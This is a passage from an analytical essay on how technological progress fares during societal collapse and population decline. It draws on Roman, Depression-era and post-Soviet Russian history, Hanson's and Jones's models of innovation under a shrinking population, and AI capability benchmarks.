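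He also points out that some regions ended up far below the level they had started from. Before the Roman conquest, Britain had successful farming, the beginnings of towns and trade with other countries. After the empire withdrew, Britain stayed poor, thinly populated and politically chaotic for centuries. This is hard to reconcile with Tainter's view that collapse brings a society down to a level it can sustain.

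### Why decline can be faster than growth

A society's decline can be shorter than its rise. Bardi, Falsini and Perissi (2018), in *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse*, built a mathematical version of Tainter's theory in which a society works like a food chain. The economy feeds on natural resources, and a "bureaucracy" of everybody who does not produce goods, including armies, courts and priests, feeds on the economy. All of it ends up as pollution.

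The simplest version has only resources and the economy. Production depends on both:

production = *k* × resources × economy

where *k* is a constant. At first there are plenty of resources, and production grows along with the economy. Later the economy is large but has little left to feed on. If the resource does not renew itself, production rises and falls in a symmetrical bell curve, like Hubbert's curve for oil.

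When Bardi and colleagues add bureaucracy and pollution to their model, the fall usually becomes steeper than the rise. Resources supply less to the economy, which must still support the bureaucracy that grew in good times. They call this a Seneca collapse, after the Roman philosopher who observed that ruin comes faster than growth. Cutting the bureaucracy during the decline does not restore the earlier prosperity, because the resources that supported it are gone.

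If they are right, a society that took two centuries to build its industry could lose it in much less time. How much less depends on constants they chose for illustration. They did not try to measure the resources or capital of any real society, so their model gives no halving time for industrial capacity.

The paper compares its model's curves with data on the Roman Empire, Japanese fishing and American whaling between 1820 and 1880. The curves fit the whaling data quite well. Shipowners sent out more and more tonnage for less and less sperm oil, and the industry collapsed. But Americans still had fuel for their lamps, because they could buy kerosene made from petroleum. The model doesn't include knowledge or invention, so it can't show people developing a substitute like kerosene.

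Bardi and colleagues do say that the decline is unavoidable "unless new resources can be found". They also say that intelligent planning could prevent overexploitation, but they think societies have rarely if ever managed it, and they did not model it either. According to *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* (2025), Tainter accepts that an economy built on innovation can delay the point at which returns decline. These models mostly assume an answer to whether invention continues during a decline, so the question has to be answered from the historical record.

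### The Roman west lost some skills and improved others

Bardi and colleagues cite evidence that Roman metal mining and other industrial activity collapsed together in the crisis of the third century, about two hundred years before the last western emperor.

Britain later lost skills that seem basic. According to the historian Bryan Ward-Perkins in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), potters there stopped using the wheel in the early fifth century and did not take it up again for almost three hundred years. A potter's wheel is simple and needs no rare materials. Potters probably stopped using it because their market disappeared. Selling hundreds of pots a week requires roads, coins and many customers, and without them there is little reason to learn the trade.

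Over the following centuries, though, northern European farmers adopted a better plough. The light Roman plough scratched a furrow, which was good enough for dry Mediterranean soils. The heavy plough cut and turned over the earth, so farmers could work the wet clay of the north. Lynn White argued in *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962) that it transformed northern agriculture. Later historians thought he gave single inventions too much credit, and they still disagree about where the plough came from, but few doubt that it was an improvement.

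Water mills also spread. The Romans had built them, some on a large scale, but Domesday Book, a survey from 1086, lists around 6,000 in England alone. Monks at Nendrum, in what is now Northern Ireland, built a tide mill in 619, while potters in Britain were still working without a wheel.

So invention continued, but slowly, and mostly in things that a village carpenter and blacksmith could make. The heavy plough did not become common in much of northern Europe until around 1000, five centuries after the western empire ended. Rome had no research laboratories, so its fall can't show whether a declining society would keep funding them. But the loss of the potter's wheel is a bad sign for any technology that needs a large market as well as people who understand it.

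### Research grew during the Great Depression

The United States had laboratories when its economy shrank in the 1930s, and they did well. Field (2003) argued in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* that the country made faster technical progress between 1929 and 1941 than in any comparable period of its history.

The economist Alexander Field's main evidence is *total factor productivity*, which is output divided by a combined measure of the labour and capital used to produce it. It rises when people get more out of the same inputs, usually through better technology or organisation. Field used John Kendrick's annual data, published in 1961. Kendrick had found slower productivity growth in the 1930s than in the 1920s, but he stopped in 1937, when about 14% of workers were still unemployed. Productivity normally looks poor when factories are half idle, so Field measured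 up to 1941, when unemployment was below 10% and the country had made only 2.5% of its military spending for 1941 to 1945.

Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, rejected the claim that the 1930s set a record. American workers were becoming better educated, and they thought some of the gains attributed to technology in Kendrick's data came from schooling. They recalculated the figures and made them comparable with those for later decades.

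| Period | Yearly productivity growth, Kendrick's data | Bakker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1919–29 | 1.97% | – |
| 1929–41 | 2.27% | 1.86% |
| 1941–48 | 1.51% | – |
| 1948–60 | – | 1.98% |
| 1960–73 | – | 2.21% |

Bakker and colleagues are probably right, since education clearly makes workers more productive. But the disagreement hardly matters for the question of decline. Even their lower figure is well above the 1.3% a year that they find for 1899 to 1941 as a whole, so the worst depression in American history did not stop technical progress or even slow it much.

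Productivity can rise because firms are still putting old inventions to use. Field (2026), in *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle*, attributes productivity growth during the Depression mainly to research, new public infrastructure and the completion of factory electrification, which had mostly happened in the 1920s. Field (2006), in *Technological Change and U.S. Productivity Growth in the Interwar Years*, reports that productivity in manufacturing, where most of the laboratories were, grew only half as fast as in the 1920s, and that advances in transport, public utilities and distribution made up the difference.

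Figures for research itself are more direct evidence. American companies founded an average of 66 research laboratories a year between 1919 and 1928, and 73 a year between 1929 and 1936. Research staff in industry rose from 6,274 in 1927 to 10,918 in 1933, at the bottom of the slump, and to 27,777 in 1940. Their inventions included nylon and Teflon. This growth came while the private economy as a whole used hardly any more labour or capital than it had in 1929.

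This is the best historical evidence against the view that research is cut first, but there are reasons not to rely on it too heavily. In the Depression, Americans produced much less than they could have. The factories, mines and trained workers were still there, and industrial capacity in the sense used here was growing. Companies could expect customers to return, so they had reason to develop new products.

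Research also employed very few people. The 27,777 were about one in 2,000 of a labour force of more than 50 million, so companies could multiply their number without taking much from anything else. By contrast, the United States, Sweden and Japan now spend about 3 to 3.5% of GDP on science, according to www1.ru's *Russia spends 6 times less on science than Israel* (2026). Doubling that in a shrinking economy would take much more from other spending.

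### Russian science after 1991

Russia in the 1990s is closer to what Greer has in mind. The Soviet Union had one of the largest scientific establishments in the world, and the state paid for about 97% of it. When the state broke up, science lost most of its funding within a few years.

| Measure | Before | Low point | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State funding of civilian science, share of national income | 1.03% (1991) | 0.28% (1998) | −73% |
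| Staff in science and related services | 100% (1990) | 44% (1998) | −56% |
| Papers in international journals | 29,000 (1994) | 22,000 (2006) | −24% |

The first two rows come from *Russian Basic Science After Ten Years of Transition and Foreign Support* (Dezhina and Graham, 2002). The first row matters most for the disagreement between Greer and his admirer, because it gives science spending as a share of an economy that was itself shrinking fast. The Russian government cut science much more sharply than the economy contracted. Dezhina and Graham explain that ministers worried less about protesting researchers than about miners, who could strike, and soldiers, who could mutiny. Institutes almost stopped buying equipment so they could keep paying salaries, and many scientists remained formally employed while earning their living elsewhere.

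The number of papers fell much less. Thomson Reuters (2010) gives the figures in the last row, and *Russian Publications in Web of Science* (Fiala and Maltseva, 2023) likewise shows a fairly steady 20,000 to 30,000 journal articles a year between 1993 and 2007. Some of the lost half of the staff may have been doing nothing, since Dezhina and Graham describe Soviet research as unproductive for its size. But the count also starts too late to include the first shock. An early draft of *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) shows a clear drop in publications across the former Soviet Union after 1991.

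Papers also appear years after the training and equipment that made them possible. Russia's output of papers was still falling in 2006, although the government had begun to restore funding in 1999. A society's research could therefore decline for a decade before the full loss was visible in its publications. The age of research staff shows the decline earlier. The share of Russian researchers in their thirties fell from 24% to 18% between 1994 and 1998.

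The result of the worked example depends heavily on the measure used. If the pace of research fell in line with the number of Russian staff, to 44% of its starting level over eight years, and then held steady, thirty years of work would take 64 years. If it fell in line with the number of papers, to 76% over twelve years, and then held steady, the same work would take 38 years. The true figure for Russia probably lies between the two.

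Foreign money also helped sustain the number of papers published. Vladimir Fortov, who had run one of the new Russian research foundations, estimated that foreign sources paid for about half of the country's basic science in 1995. The financier George Soros gave many scientists $500 each, then about a year's salary. To qualify, a scientist needed three publications in leading journals since 1988. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017) used this rule to compare scientists who just qualified with similar scientists who just missed out. The grants more than doubled the publications of scientists near the threshold and led many to stay in science.

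More than 28,000 scientists received a $500 grant, so the programme cost roughly $14 million. This is encouraging for a society in decline, because very little money can keep a lot of research going when scientists are close to giving up, as long as somebody has the money and wants to spend it.

Russian science eventually recovered. *Science and Technology Indicators in the Russian Federation* (Diachenko, Ditkovskiy and colleagues, 2019) reports that real spending on research in 2017 was more than two and a half times its 1995 level, though the number of research staff had fallen by another third. Journal articles reached 65,680 in 2021, partly because the government had pressed universities to publish in international journals. The recovery may not last. www1.ru reports that the number of Russian articles in Scopus, another large database, has since fallen by 24%, and that state funding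 of civilian science is at its lowest share of GDP in fifteen years.

### Did computing ignore wars and depressions?

Ray Kurzweil has long argued that economic trouble has little effect on progress in computing. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he plotted how many calculations per second a thousand dollars could buy, from the mechanical calculators of around 1900 through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. By his estimate, speed per dollar doubled about every three years early in the century and every year by the end. He sees no interruption during the world wars or the Depression.

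The overall rise is real, but an interruption is hard to see on a logarithmic chart. If machines normally improve twofold every three years and progress stops for five years, they end up about three times worse than the trend. A factor of three is barely visible on a chart that covers more than a dozen powers of ten. Kurzweil also had data on only a handful of machines from between the wars, so a pause of several years could fall between two points.

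The economist William Nordhaus examined the history of computing more closely in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), and found a major break in the trend around the Second World War, after which progress was much faster. Kurzweil is therefore wrong that war made no difference, since it helped computing. Governments wanted machines to break codes and calculate the paths of shells, and would pay almost any price for them. But Field says that productivity in American manufacturing "plummeted" between 1941 and 1945, as factories switched to unfamiliar products and ran short of materials.

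Kurzweil's chart also follows the best machines in the world, wherever they are. In 1943 an air raid on Berlin destroyed the Z3, the programmable computer that Konrad Zuse had completed two years earlier. German computing suffered badly, but the curve kept rising because engineers in Britain and the United States were building faster machines.

The chart supports the claim that computing can get through a bad decade when somebody important wants it. It can't support much more, because the world economy grew enormously over the same century and no computer industry has yet been through fifty years of falling capacity.

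### How practical knowledge disappears

A society can also lose technologies it already has. Engineers write down designs, temperatures and quantities, but rarely everything that makes a process work. For example, operators learn to recognise a bad batch by sight, and a process may depend on a property of a supplier's material that nobody specified. While production continues, new workers learn from experienced ones. Once it stops, the workers retire, suppliers close and owners scrap the special tools.

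The American nuclear weapons programme had this problem with Fogbank, a classified material needed for the W76 warhead. A plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee made Fogbank until 1989. When the government decided to refurbish the warheads, it found that it no longer knew how to make the material. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in 2009 that the weapons agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the experts had retired or left. The difficulties cost $69 million and delayed the programme by at least a year.

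Better records would not have been enough, because the original makers did not know that their process depended on an impurity in one raw material. According to the Los Alamos laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, engineers rebuilt the process from the records they had, but the product was faulty. They eventually traced the fault to the modern version of that material, which was purer than the old one and lacked the impurity.

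The engineers eventually succeeded, with a great deal of money and a government that badly wanted the result. A declining society might recover a few important processes this way, but not hundreds at once. It would do better to keep production going on a small scale, even at a loss, than to stop and try to restart later. For the same reason, a series of sudden crises may do more damage than a steady decline at the same average rate. If a factory shrinks by a third over fifty years, its workers can still train their successors, but if it closes for fifteen years, there may be nobody left to teach new workers.

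Something like this may have happened in Russia without showing up in the number of papers. Design organisations turned research into things factories could build. Diachenko and colleagues count 548 of them in 1995 and 273 in 2017. Organisations for construction design and exploration fell from 207 to 23. Over the same period, the number of universities and colleges doing research more than doubled. The comparison is rough because the classification changed in 2005, but it suggests that Russia's ability to build declined more than its ability to publish.

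### What if there is nobody to borrow from?

Each of these societies could draw on others that were doing better. Western Europe recovered much of Greek science in the twelfth century through translations from Arabic, and learned about paper from the Islamic world. The United States took in some of Europe's best physicists during the 1930s. Russia had foreign grants, journals and technology. Diachenko and colleagues report that in 2000 Russia earned slightly more from selling technology abroad than it spent on buying it. By 2017 it was spending nearly three times as much as it earned.

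Other countries also preserved much of what Russian science lost when researchers emigrated. In a separate study of migration, Ganguli found that after Russian scientists moved to the United States, other researchers there began to cite their Soviet-era papers more often. But even a rich country had a limited capacity to absorb these scientists. Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, found that Americans who worked on the same topics as the newcomers became less productive, and that some moved to weaker universities or stopped publishing.

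If the whole world declined at once, scientists would have no Soros grants from outside and few good laboratories to move to. *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* notes that Tainter studied societies far smaller and simpler than today's global economy, whose countries depend heavily on one another. That dependence could make a modern decline worse than past ones, because a failure in one country can stop factories in many others.

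However, regions would probably not all decline at the same time and speed. Even within the Roman Empire, the East survived while the West collapsed. If the regions that do most of the world's research declined late or slowly, scientists from elsewhere could still move there, and the Russian experience would be a fair guide. If those regions declined first, their researchers would have to find somewhere else with the money and equipment to continue, and neither the Russian nor the Roman case shows how easily a whole research system can move.

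## How much invention could a shrinking world still produce?

Economists have done more to quantify how falling population would affect research than they have for any other possible cause of a worldwide decline. By two well-known calculations, a world past its peak could still produce about thirty to a hundred years' worth of progress at past rates, though it would take far longer.

### Hanson's argument

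In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Robin Hanson argues that innovation will fall along with the world's population. He assumes that the rate of innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy, which in turn roughly follows population. He expects population to peak in about thirty years and then fall, because women in most countries are having too few children to replace their own generation.

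Hanson bases the first premise on experience, since firms and governments have long tried to promote local innovation by other means without much success. He treats the second premise as an approximation. Output might fall more slowly than population at first, while innovation is still high, and more quickly later, as firms lose the advantages of large scale.

He imagines a world economy that grows at its past rate until some date and then shrinks at a constant rate for ever. He then calculates how long an economy that kept growing would take to match the total output the shrinking one will ever produce. That length of time is the *years' worth of innovation* the shrinking economy has left.

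Suppose both economies produce one unit a year at the switch. The growing one doubles every *D* years and the shrinking one halves every *H* years, so after *t* years

growing output = 2^(*t*/*D*)

shrinking output = 2^(−*t*/*H*)

The shrinking economy produces half as much in each halving time as in the one before, so its output over all future time adds up to a finite total, *H*/ln 2, or about 1.44 × *H*. In its first *T* years the growing economy produces (*D*/ln 2) × (2^(*T*/*D*) − 1). When the two totals are equal, ln 2 cancels:

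*D* × (2^(*T*/*D*) − 1) = *H*

and therefore

*T* = *D* × log₂(1 + *H*/*D*)

If *H* equals *D*, *T* also equals *D*, so a growing economy would produce in one doubling time as much as the shrinking economy has left to produce.

Hanson takes *D* to be 23.9 years, the average since 1980, and calculates *H* from fertility. If a generation lasts thirty years and a stable population needs 2.1 children per woman, a fertility rate of 1.05 halves the population every thirty years.

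| Children per woman | Halving time | Years' worth after the switch | Including 30 years before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 30 years | 28 | 58 |
| 1.48 | 60 years | 43 | 73 |
| 1.77 | 120 years | 62 | 92 |

Hanson gives 1.68 children for the bottom row, which looks like a mistake because his other two figures imply 1.77. At 1.68, the halving time would be about 93 years and the total would be 85 years' worth.

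The slip hardly matters because the formula is not very sensitive to the halving time. Making the decline four times slower adds only 34 years' worth of innovation. If *D* is 20 years, the average since 1961, the middle row falls from 73 to 70. Hanson concludes that the world should expect at most a century's worth of further innovation, and perhaps only half that, before a pause of several centuries.

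Hanson converts the 73 years' worth of innovation into a date of about 2097, by which he means that the shrinking world would never get beyond what uninterrupted growth would have achieved by then, at least until population recovered. Innovation would continue after 2097, but ever more slowly. It would take sixty years after the switch to produce half of the remaining innovation, another sixty to produce half of the rest, and so on.

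A commenter on the post suggested counting the remaining years of innovation at the current rate, and estimated 2 × *H* after the switch. The correct multiple is 1.44, so a halving time of 60 years leaves the equivalent of 87 years of research at the peak level. Hanson's formula counts the same research as 43 years because a growing economy would have done more research each year.

The two measures suit different forecasts. Suppose engineers say at the switch that a project needs forty years with its present staff and budget. A society with a halving time of 60 years would finish it in about 54. If the engineers instead base the forty years on past trends, they are assuming that research will keep growing, and the project needs about 75 years of work at the present level. The shrinking society would then take almost 180 years, and by that time its economy would be an eighth of its peak size.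 A forty-year forecast can therefore imply a short delay or something close to permanent loss, depending on whether it assumes constant or growing research.

### Jones's ceiling on knowledge

Hanson's calculation is deliberately crude. Charles Jones's *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022) applies the standard economic theory of ideas to a shrinking population and also finds that progress approaches a limit. Economists had mostly studied constant or growing populations. In the standard theory, more people produce more ideas, and these make everyone richer because everyone can use an idea at once, unlike a barrel of oil.

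His equation for new ideas is

growth rate of knowledge = *α* × *N*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

Here *N* is the population, *A* is the stock of knowledge and *α* is how productive people are at finding ideas. If *λ* is below 1, doubling the population less than doubles the number of new ideas. If *β* is above zero, ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. Everybody in the model can have ideas while doing an ordinary job, so there is no separate research budget to cut.

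In a 2021 talk with the same title, Jones gave an example in which income per person is growing by 2% a year when population starts to fall by 1% a year. If ideas get no harder to find, income growth slows in proportion to population, to about 1.98% the next year and so on. The growth rates for all future years add up to 2% divided by 1%, or 2, so with compounding, income levels off at e², or about 7.4 times its starting level.

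In the other version *β* is 3, a value Jones takes from case studies of how much research successive improvements have needed. Once knowledge has doubled, the same number of people can expand it only an eighth as fast in percentage terms. With *λ* equal to 1 and income proportional to knowledge,

final income / starting income = (1 + 3 × 2% / 1%)^(1/3) = 7^(1/3) = 1.9

The published paper starts from 1% growth instead and finds that income ends up 60 to 90% higher if ideas get harder to find, and 170% higher if they don't. In both cases income levels off, without ever falling, while the population dwindles, which Jones calls the *Empty Planet* result.

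The path towards the ceiling matters as much as the ceiling's height. The table shows the 2% example, with starting income set to 1, alongside a world with a constant population.

| Years after decline begins | Population left | Income if ideas get no harder | Income if ideas get harder | Same, with constant population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 37% | 3.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
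| 200 | 14% | 5.6 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Eventually | 0% | 7.4 | 1.9 | No ceiling |

If ideas are getting harder to find, population decline reduces income only slightly in the first fifty years. Income reaches 1.5 times its starting level instead of 1.6, even though the world has lost almost two-fifths of its people. Most of the slowdown would have happened without the population decline. Falling population therefore threatens a technology that is a few decades away much less than one that is two centuries away.

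At 2% a year, income takes 32 years to grow by a factor of 1.9 and 100 years to grow by a factor of 7.4. For the same 1% decline, a halving time of 69 years, Hanson's formula gives 47 years after the switch. The units differ slightly, because Hanson measures against growth in total world output and Jones against income per person, but all three answers depend on how much research a shrinking population can do in total. A population that shrinks by 1% a year does as much research in its whole future as a constant one would do in 100 years. That research produces 100 years of growth if ideas get no harder to find, but only 32 if they get harder to find and each year's research adds less than the last.

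Hanson and Jones broadly agree, but both assume that research depends on the number of people, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Both also leave out the loss of knowledge, though Jones notes that if knowledge decayed at a constant rate, living standards in his model would fall instead of levelling off. He mentions Tasmania, where a small, isolated population lost technology over thousands of years, but thinks modern ways of storing knowledge may prevent this. The trouble with Fogbank is a reason to be less confident that they would.

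Jones also examined whether a society could escape this decline by deciding to have more children. In his model, it can if it acts early enough. If it waits too long, it has so much knowledge for each remaining person that another person's ideas would add very little, and even the best policy then lets the population keep shrinking.

### When will population peak, and how fast will it fall?

The United Nations' main forecast puts the start of population decline later than Hanson's thirty years. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports that the UN's medium projection from 2024 has population peaking at 10.29 billion in 2084 and falling only to 10.18 billion by 2100. If that is right, the decline is 58 years away. Even with a halving time of 60 years after that, Hanson's formula gives 101 years' worth of innovation, slightly more than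 his upper limit.

Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, expect the world's population to peak at about nine billion around 2056, almost exactly when Hanson does. They calculate that the world's fertility rate in 2026 is at most 2.19 children per woman, while a stable population needs about 2.20. That is slightly above the usual 2.1 because more children die young in some countries. The gap between 2.19 and 2.20 is well within measurement error, but they found fertility falling in 219 of the 236 countries and territories they studied, with no sign of levelling off.

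The UN's record favours the earlier date for peak population, because it has repeatedly overestimated births. Its projection of world population in 2100 fell by about a billion between the 2015 and 2024 editions. *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, compared with about 30% a decade earlier. UN demographers predicted 350,000 births in South Korea in 2023, but there were 230,000, as Thompson reports in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*. Peak-oil forecasters also erred repeatedly in one direction, but their errors were a reason to move the predicted peak later.

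But an early peak need not mean a fast decline. In the UN's low-fertility scenario, which Fernández-Villaverde says is practically identical to his own forecast, population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7.0 billion by 2100, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026). At that average rate of decline, 0.5% a year, population would halve in about 136 years, more slowly than in any of Hanson's three cases.

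Population keeps growing for 15 to 30 years after fertility drops below replacement, and then falls gently at first. Demographers call this momentum. Fernández-Villaverde gives the example of a couple with one child. They are not replacing themselves, but while their own parents are alive, the child still makes the family larger. Hanson's formula switches suddenly to a constant rate of decline, which makes the first decades after the peak look worse than they would be. He also points out an error in the other direction, since the formula assumes that growth doesn't slow before the peak, when in fact it would.

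The economy could also keep growing after population peaks. In Jones's 2% example, total output rises for 13 more years if ideas get harder to find, and for 69 if they don't, because income per person rises faster than population falls. If research depends on output, as Hanson assumes, this growth would postpone the decline in research.

In one model that Jones discusses, income per person in a shrinking population grows forever because fewer and fewer people share the same machines and buildings. Jones objects that capital in this model never wears out. Real capital loses 3 to 5% or more of its value each year, while populations shrink by perhaps 1%, so the inherited capital would shrink faster than the population.

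### Where the children are

A world average hides large differences between regions. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick expect fertility to recover slightly at most, and they guess at where it will settle. The last two columns use Hanson's formula and thirty-year generations.

| Region | Children per woman | Halving time | Years' worth after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia | About 1 | 28 years | 27 |
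| Latin America | About 1.2 | 37 years | 32 |
| Northern Europe | About 1.5 | 62 years | 44 |
| Very religious societies | 1.8 | 135 years | 65 |

Their guesses fall almost exactly within the range that Hanson chose. But Jones says that new ideas depend on the population of the countries that produce them. East Asia does a great deal of the world's research, and on these guesses it would lose half its people every generation. Hanson adds that young people innovate more, and that innovation is probably lower in Africa, the last region with high fertility. Research could therefore shrink faster than world population, unless people in the growing regions get the schools and laboratories to take it over.

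Hanson doubts that fertility could recover by itself. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Robin Hanson on Declining Fertility Rates*, he says that past empires recognised low birth rates as a problem and failed to solve it, and that America's baby boom after the Second World War lasted only a decade or two. But governments have never faced a worldwide shortage of young workers, so the failure of Roman edicts to raise birth rates is weak evidence about what a rich modern state could do if its leaders were frightened enough.

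Some groups already have many children. Jones cites ultraorthodox Jews in Israel, who have had more than seven children per woman in recent decades, and the Amish have doubled about every twenty years. Hanson expects groups like these to make world population grow again eventually, but they are still very small. There were 378,190 Amish in 2023, according to a commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. If they doubled every twenty years, they would take about 160 years to reach 100 million. Their growth has also slowed since 2012. On the earlier trend, there would have been almost 600,000 by 2023. High-fertility groups can limit how long a population decline lasts, but they are unlikely to prevent one this century.

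### Could fewer people do as much research?

Hanson's first premise is easier to dispute than his population forecast. Only a small share of people do research, and a shrinking society could increase that share. Each doubling of the share offsets one halving of the population. If the population fell by 1% a year, gradually doubling the share would keep the number of researchers constant for 69 years. Most rich countries spend only a few per cent of GDP on science, so they could in principle afford a doubling.

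Rich countries have long relied on this. Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, attributes part of American growth since the 1950s to longer education and a rising share of spending on ideas. Neither can keep rising for ever, because people can't spend their whole lives at school and a society can't employ everybody in laboratories. According to For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, such temporary forces account for 1.7 percentage points of the 2% annual growth. If they run out before population peaks, growth will already be slow when the decline begins.

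The same discussion mentions a large reserve of talent. Poverty in China and India kept many able people out of research, and social barriers kept out many women. Better opportunities for them could add a great many researchers even as the population fell. This is probably the best answer to Hanson that doesn't involve machines, at least for the next half century.

Raising the share of people in research might still not be enough. If the share rises just fast enough to hold the number of researchers steady for 69 years and then stops rising, then with a 1% annual decline, total future research goes up from 100 years at the starting level to 169. On Hanson's scale, it rises from 47 years' worth to 61. Taxpayers would also have to spend twice the share of their income on science while supporting more and more pensioners. The Russian government cut science spending when money was short.

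A commenter on Overcoming Bias thinks that with much better institutions, a population a tenth as large could innovate more than the world does now. In Hanson's formula, doubling the innovation from the same economy has the same effect as doubling the halving time. For a halving time of 60 years, that adds 19 years' worth of innovation. Getting ten times as much would raise the total after the switch from 43 years' worth to about 112. Hanson would reply that governments have wanted better innovation policy for decades and nobody has found a way to double its results. David Bloom, an economist at Harvard, and his co-authors are more optimistic about policy in general, and think a consistent response could mitigate most of the harm from low fertility. They mean economic harm as a whole, so this doesn't show that a government could double the rate of invention.

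Another commenter offers the Black Death as a counterexample, since Europe lost half its people between 1350 and 1450 and the Renaissance followed. But the plague did not make Europe's population shrink for ever, and in Jones's model knowledge reaches a ceiling only if the decline is endless. A small, stable population keeps adding to knowledge without limit, though slowly. Europe's population also began to grow again during the Renaissance, so the period is a better guide to a recovery than to a decline lasting centuries.

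*From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) gives a more abstract version of the case for optimism. It models an economy where research and capital reinforce each other. In this model, productivity and output can outpace a falling population if the effect of research is strong enough. The economy could still shrink, because output falling by 0.5% a year outpaces a population falling by 1%.

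Some of Hanson's readers doubt that innovation can decline slowly. One argues that modern supply chains are too complex and change too often to run without constant invention. A society would need so many engineers to keep production going that innovation would continue anyway, so it must either stay competent or collapse quickly. Another reader replies, convincingly, that the innovation needed to maintain capacity might not increase it. Engineers who spend their careers finding substitutes for parts that nobody makes any more are inventing things, but this doesn't bring fusion power any closer. If maintenance takes up a larger share of engineers' time as the population falls, research on new technologies will shrink faster than the number of engineers.

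### Machines in place of missing researchers

All these calculations assume that only people have ideas. Hanson and Jones both say that AI could change this. In Jones's equation, the growth of knowledge depends on *N*, the number of people. If machines can do the same work, *N* becomes people plus machines, and it need not fall when the population does.

Using machines to do research would also remove a limit on growth that has always existed. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) derives this limit from a model similar to Jones's, in which the long-run growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of population. Biology restricts how fast people can multiply, so it also restricts economic growth. A factory can produce another machine far more quickly than a family can raise and educate another researcher, and some of the income from the machines' discoveries would pay for more machines.

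Economists disagree about how large the effect would be. Some expect world output to grow by 30% a year or more. The economist Naudé, working with co-authors, concluded that such an explosion is not imminent. But a much smaller effect could prevent an innovation pause. If the population falls by 1% a year, machines have to replace only about two-fifths of the research workforce in the first fifty years to keep research constant. An AI that made each human researcher 1% more productive every year would have the same effect.

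Machines also have to become cheap enough to meet Hanson's condition before the population falls too far, so the outcome depends on which happens first. Suppose research falls by 2% a year from now, roughly the rate that 1.2 children per woman would eventually produce. All future research would then add up to only 50 years of work at today's level. Suppose also that life extension needs 60 such years, so that people alone would never achieve it, and that research grows by 3% a year once advanced AI arrives. Whether life extension is ever achieved then depends on how much research AI itself still needs.

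| Research still needed for AI, at today's level | AI arrives | Capacity at that point | Life extension arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | Year 26 | 60% | Year 62 |
| 30 years | Year 46 | 40% | Year 85 |
| 45 years | Year 115 | 10% | Year 172 |
| 55 years | Never | – | Never |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how AI differs from the other technologies. Unlike a delay in fusion, a delay in AI also delays or prevents everything that a shrinking population can't finish without it. The third row is probably too hopeful, because a society with a tenth of today's capacity might not be able to build enough machines to start growing again.

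In about late 2023, Hanson wrote that despite the excitement over recent progress, it would be "quite a challenge" to reach human-level AI before the innovation pause he expected. He was just as cautious about life extension and artificial wombs. *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, another post on his blog, gives his default forecast as a decline lasting several centuries, with the innovation pause starting in about forty years. He sees only an "off chance" that human-level AI or greatly extended lives will come first.

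Hanson doesn't seem to have published a revised estimate. In 2026 a reader of one of his posts on AI remarked that Hanson appeared to have changed his mind, since he used to think human-level AI was decades or even centuries away. Someone, apparently Hanson, replied that he had said nothing about timescales.

Hanson's formula shows how much innovation is left, but his doubt that it will be enough for AI rests on a separate judgement of how much AI still needs. On his own figures, at least 58 years' worth of innovation is still to come, including 30 years' worth before the economy starts to shrink. Someone who thinks AI is twenty years away on present trends can accept all three of his premises and still expect it before the decline begins. Such forecasts are disputed, and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* notes that models still struggle with complex work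 in the real world. But a twenty-year forecast would have to be wrong by decades for population decline to make AI miss Hanson's deadline.

The economist Scott Sumner goes further and argues that AI makes population forecasts unreliable. In *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, he imagines robots no smarter than humans doing almost all jobs. People might then have so many entertainments that they wanted even fewer children, or so much free time and help that large families became the centre of life. Sumner says he has no idea which would happen. Hanson's forecast for the later centuries of decline therefore assumes that advanced AI is never developed, so it can't be used as evidence for that assumption.

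## How near is advanced AI, and how much would scarcer computing delay it?

In about late 2023, Hanson doubted that AI would arrive before the innovation pause, and AI has improved a great deal since then. But each year companies have also used roughly four times as much compute to train leading models as the year before. A declining society could not sustain that growth, and progress in AI would probably slow well before the number of working chips began to fall.

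### What AI can do in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, tests AI systems on tasks that skilled people have also completed, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A system's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the system succeeds half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these figures:

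| Model | Released | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last figure is very uncertain. METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. It also says that the people in the comparison are new to each project, so someone who already knew the work could often finish much sooner.

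AI has also advanced quickly in mathematics. In late 2023 Claude, the AI made by the company Anthropic, could not even look at a photo. In 2026 AI helped to settle a problem that had defeated mathematicians for 87 years, as the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

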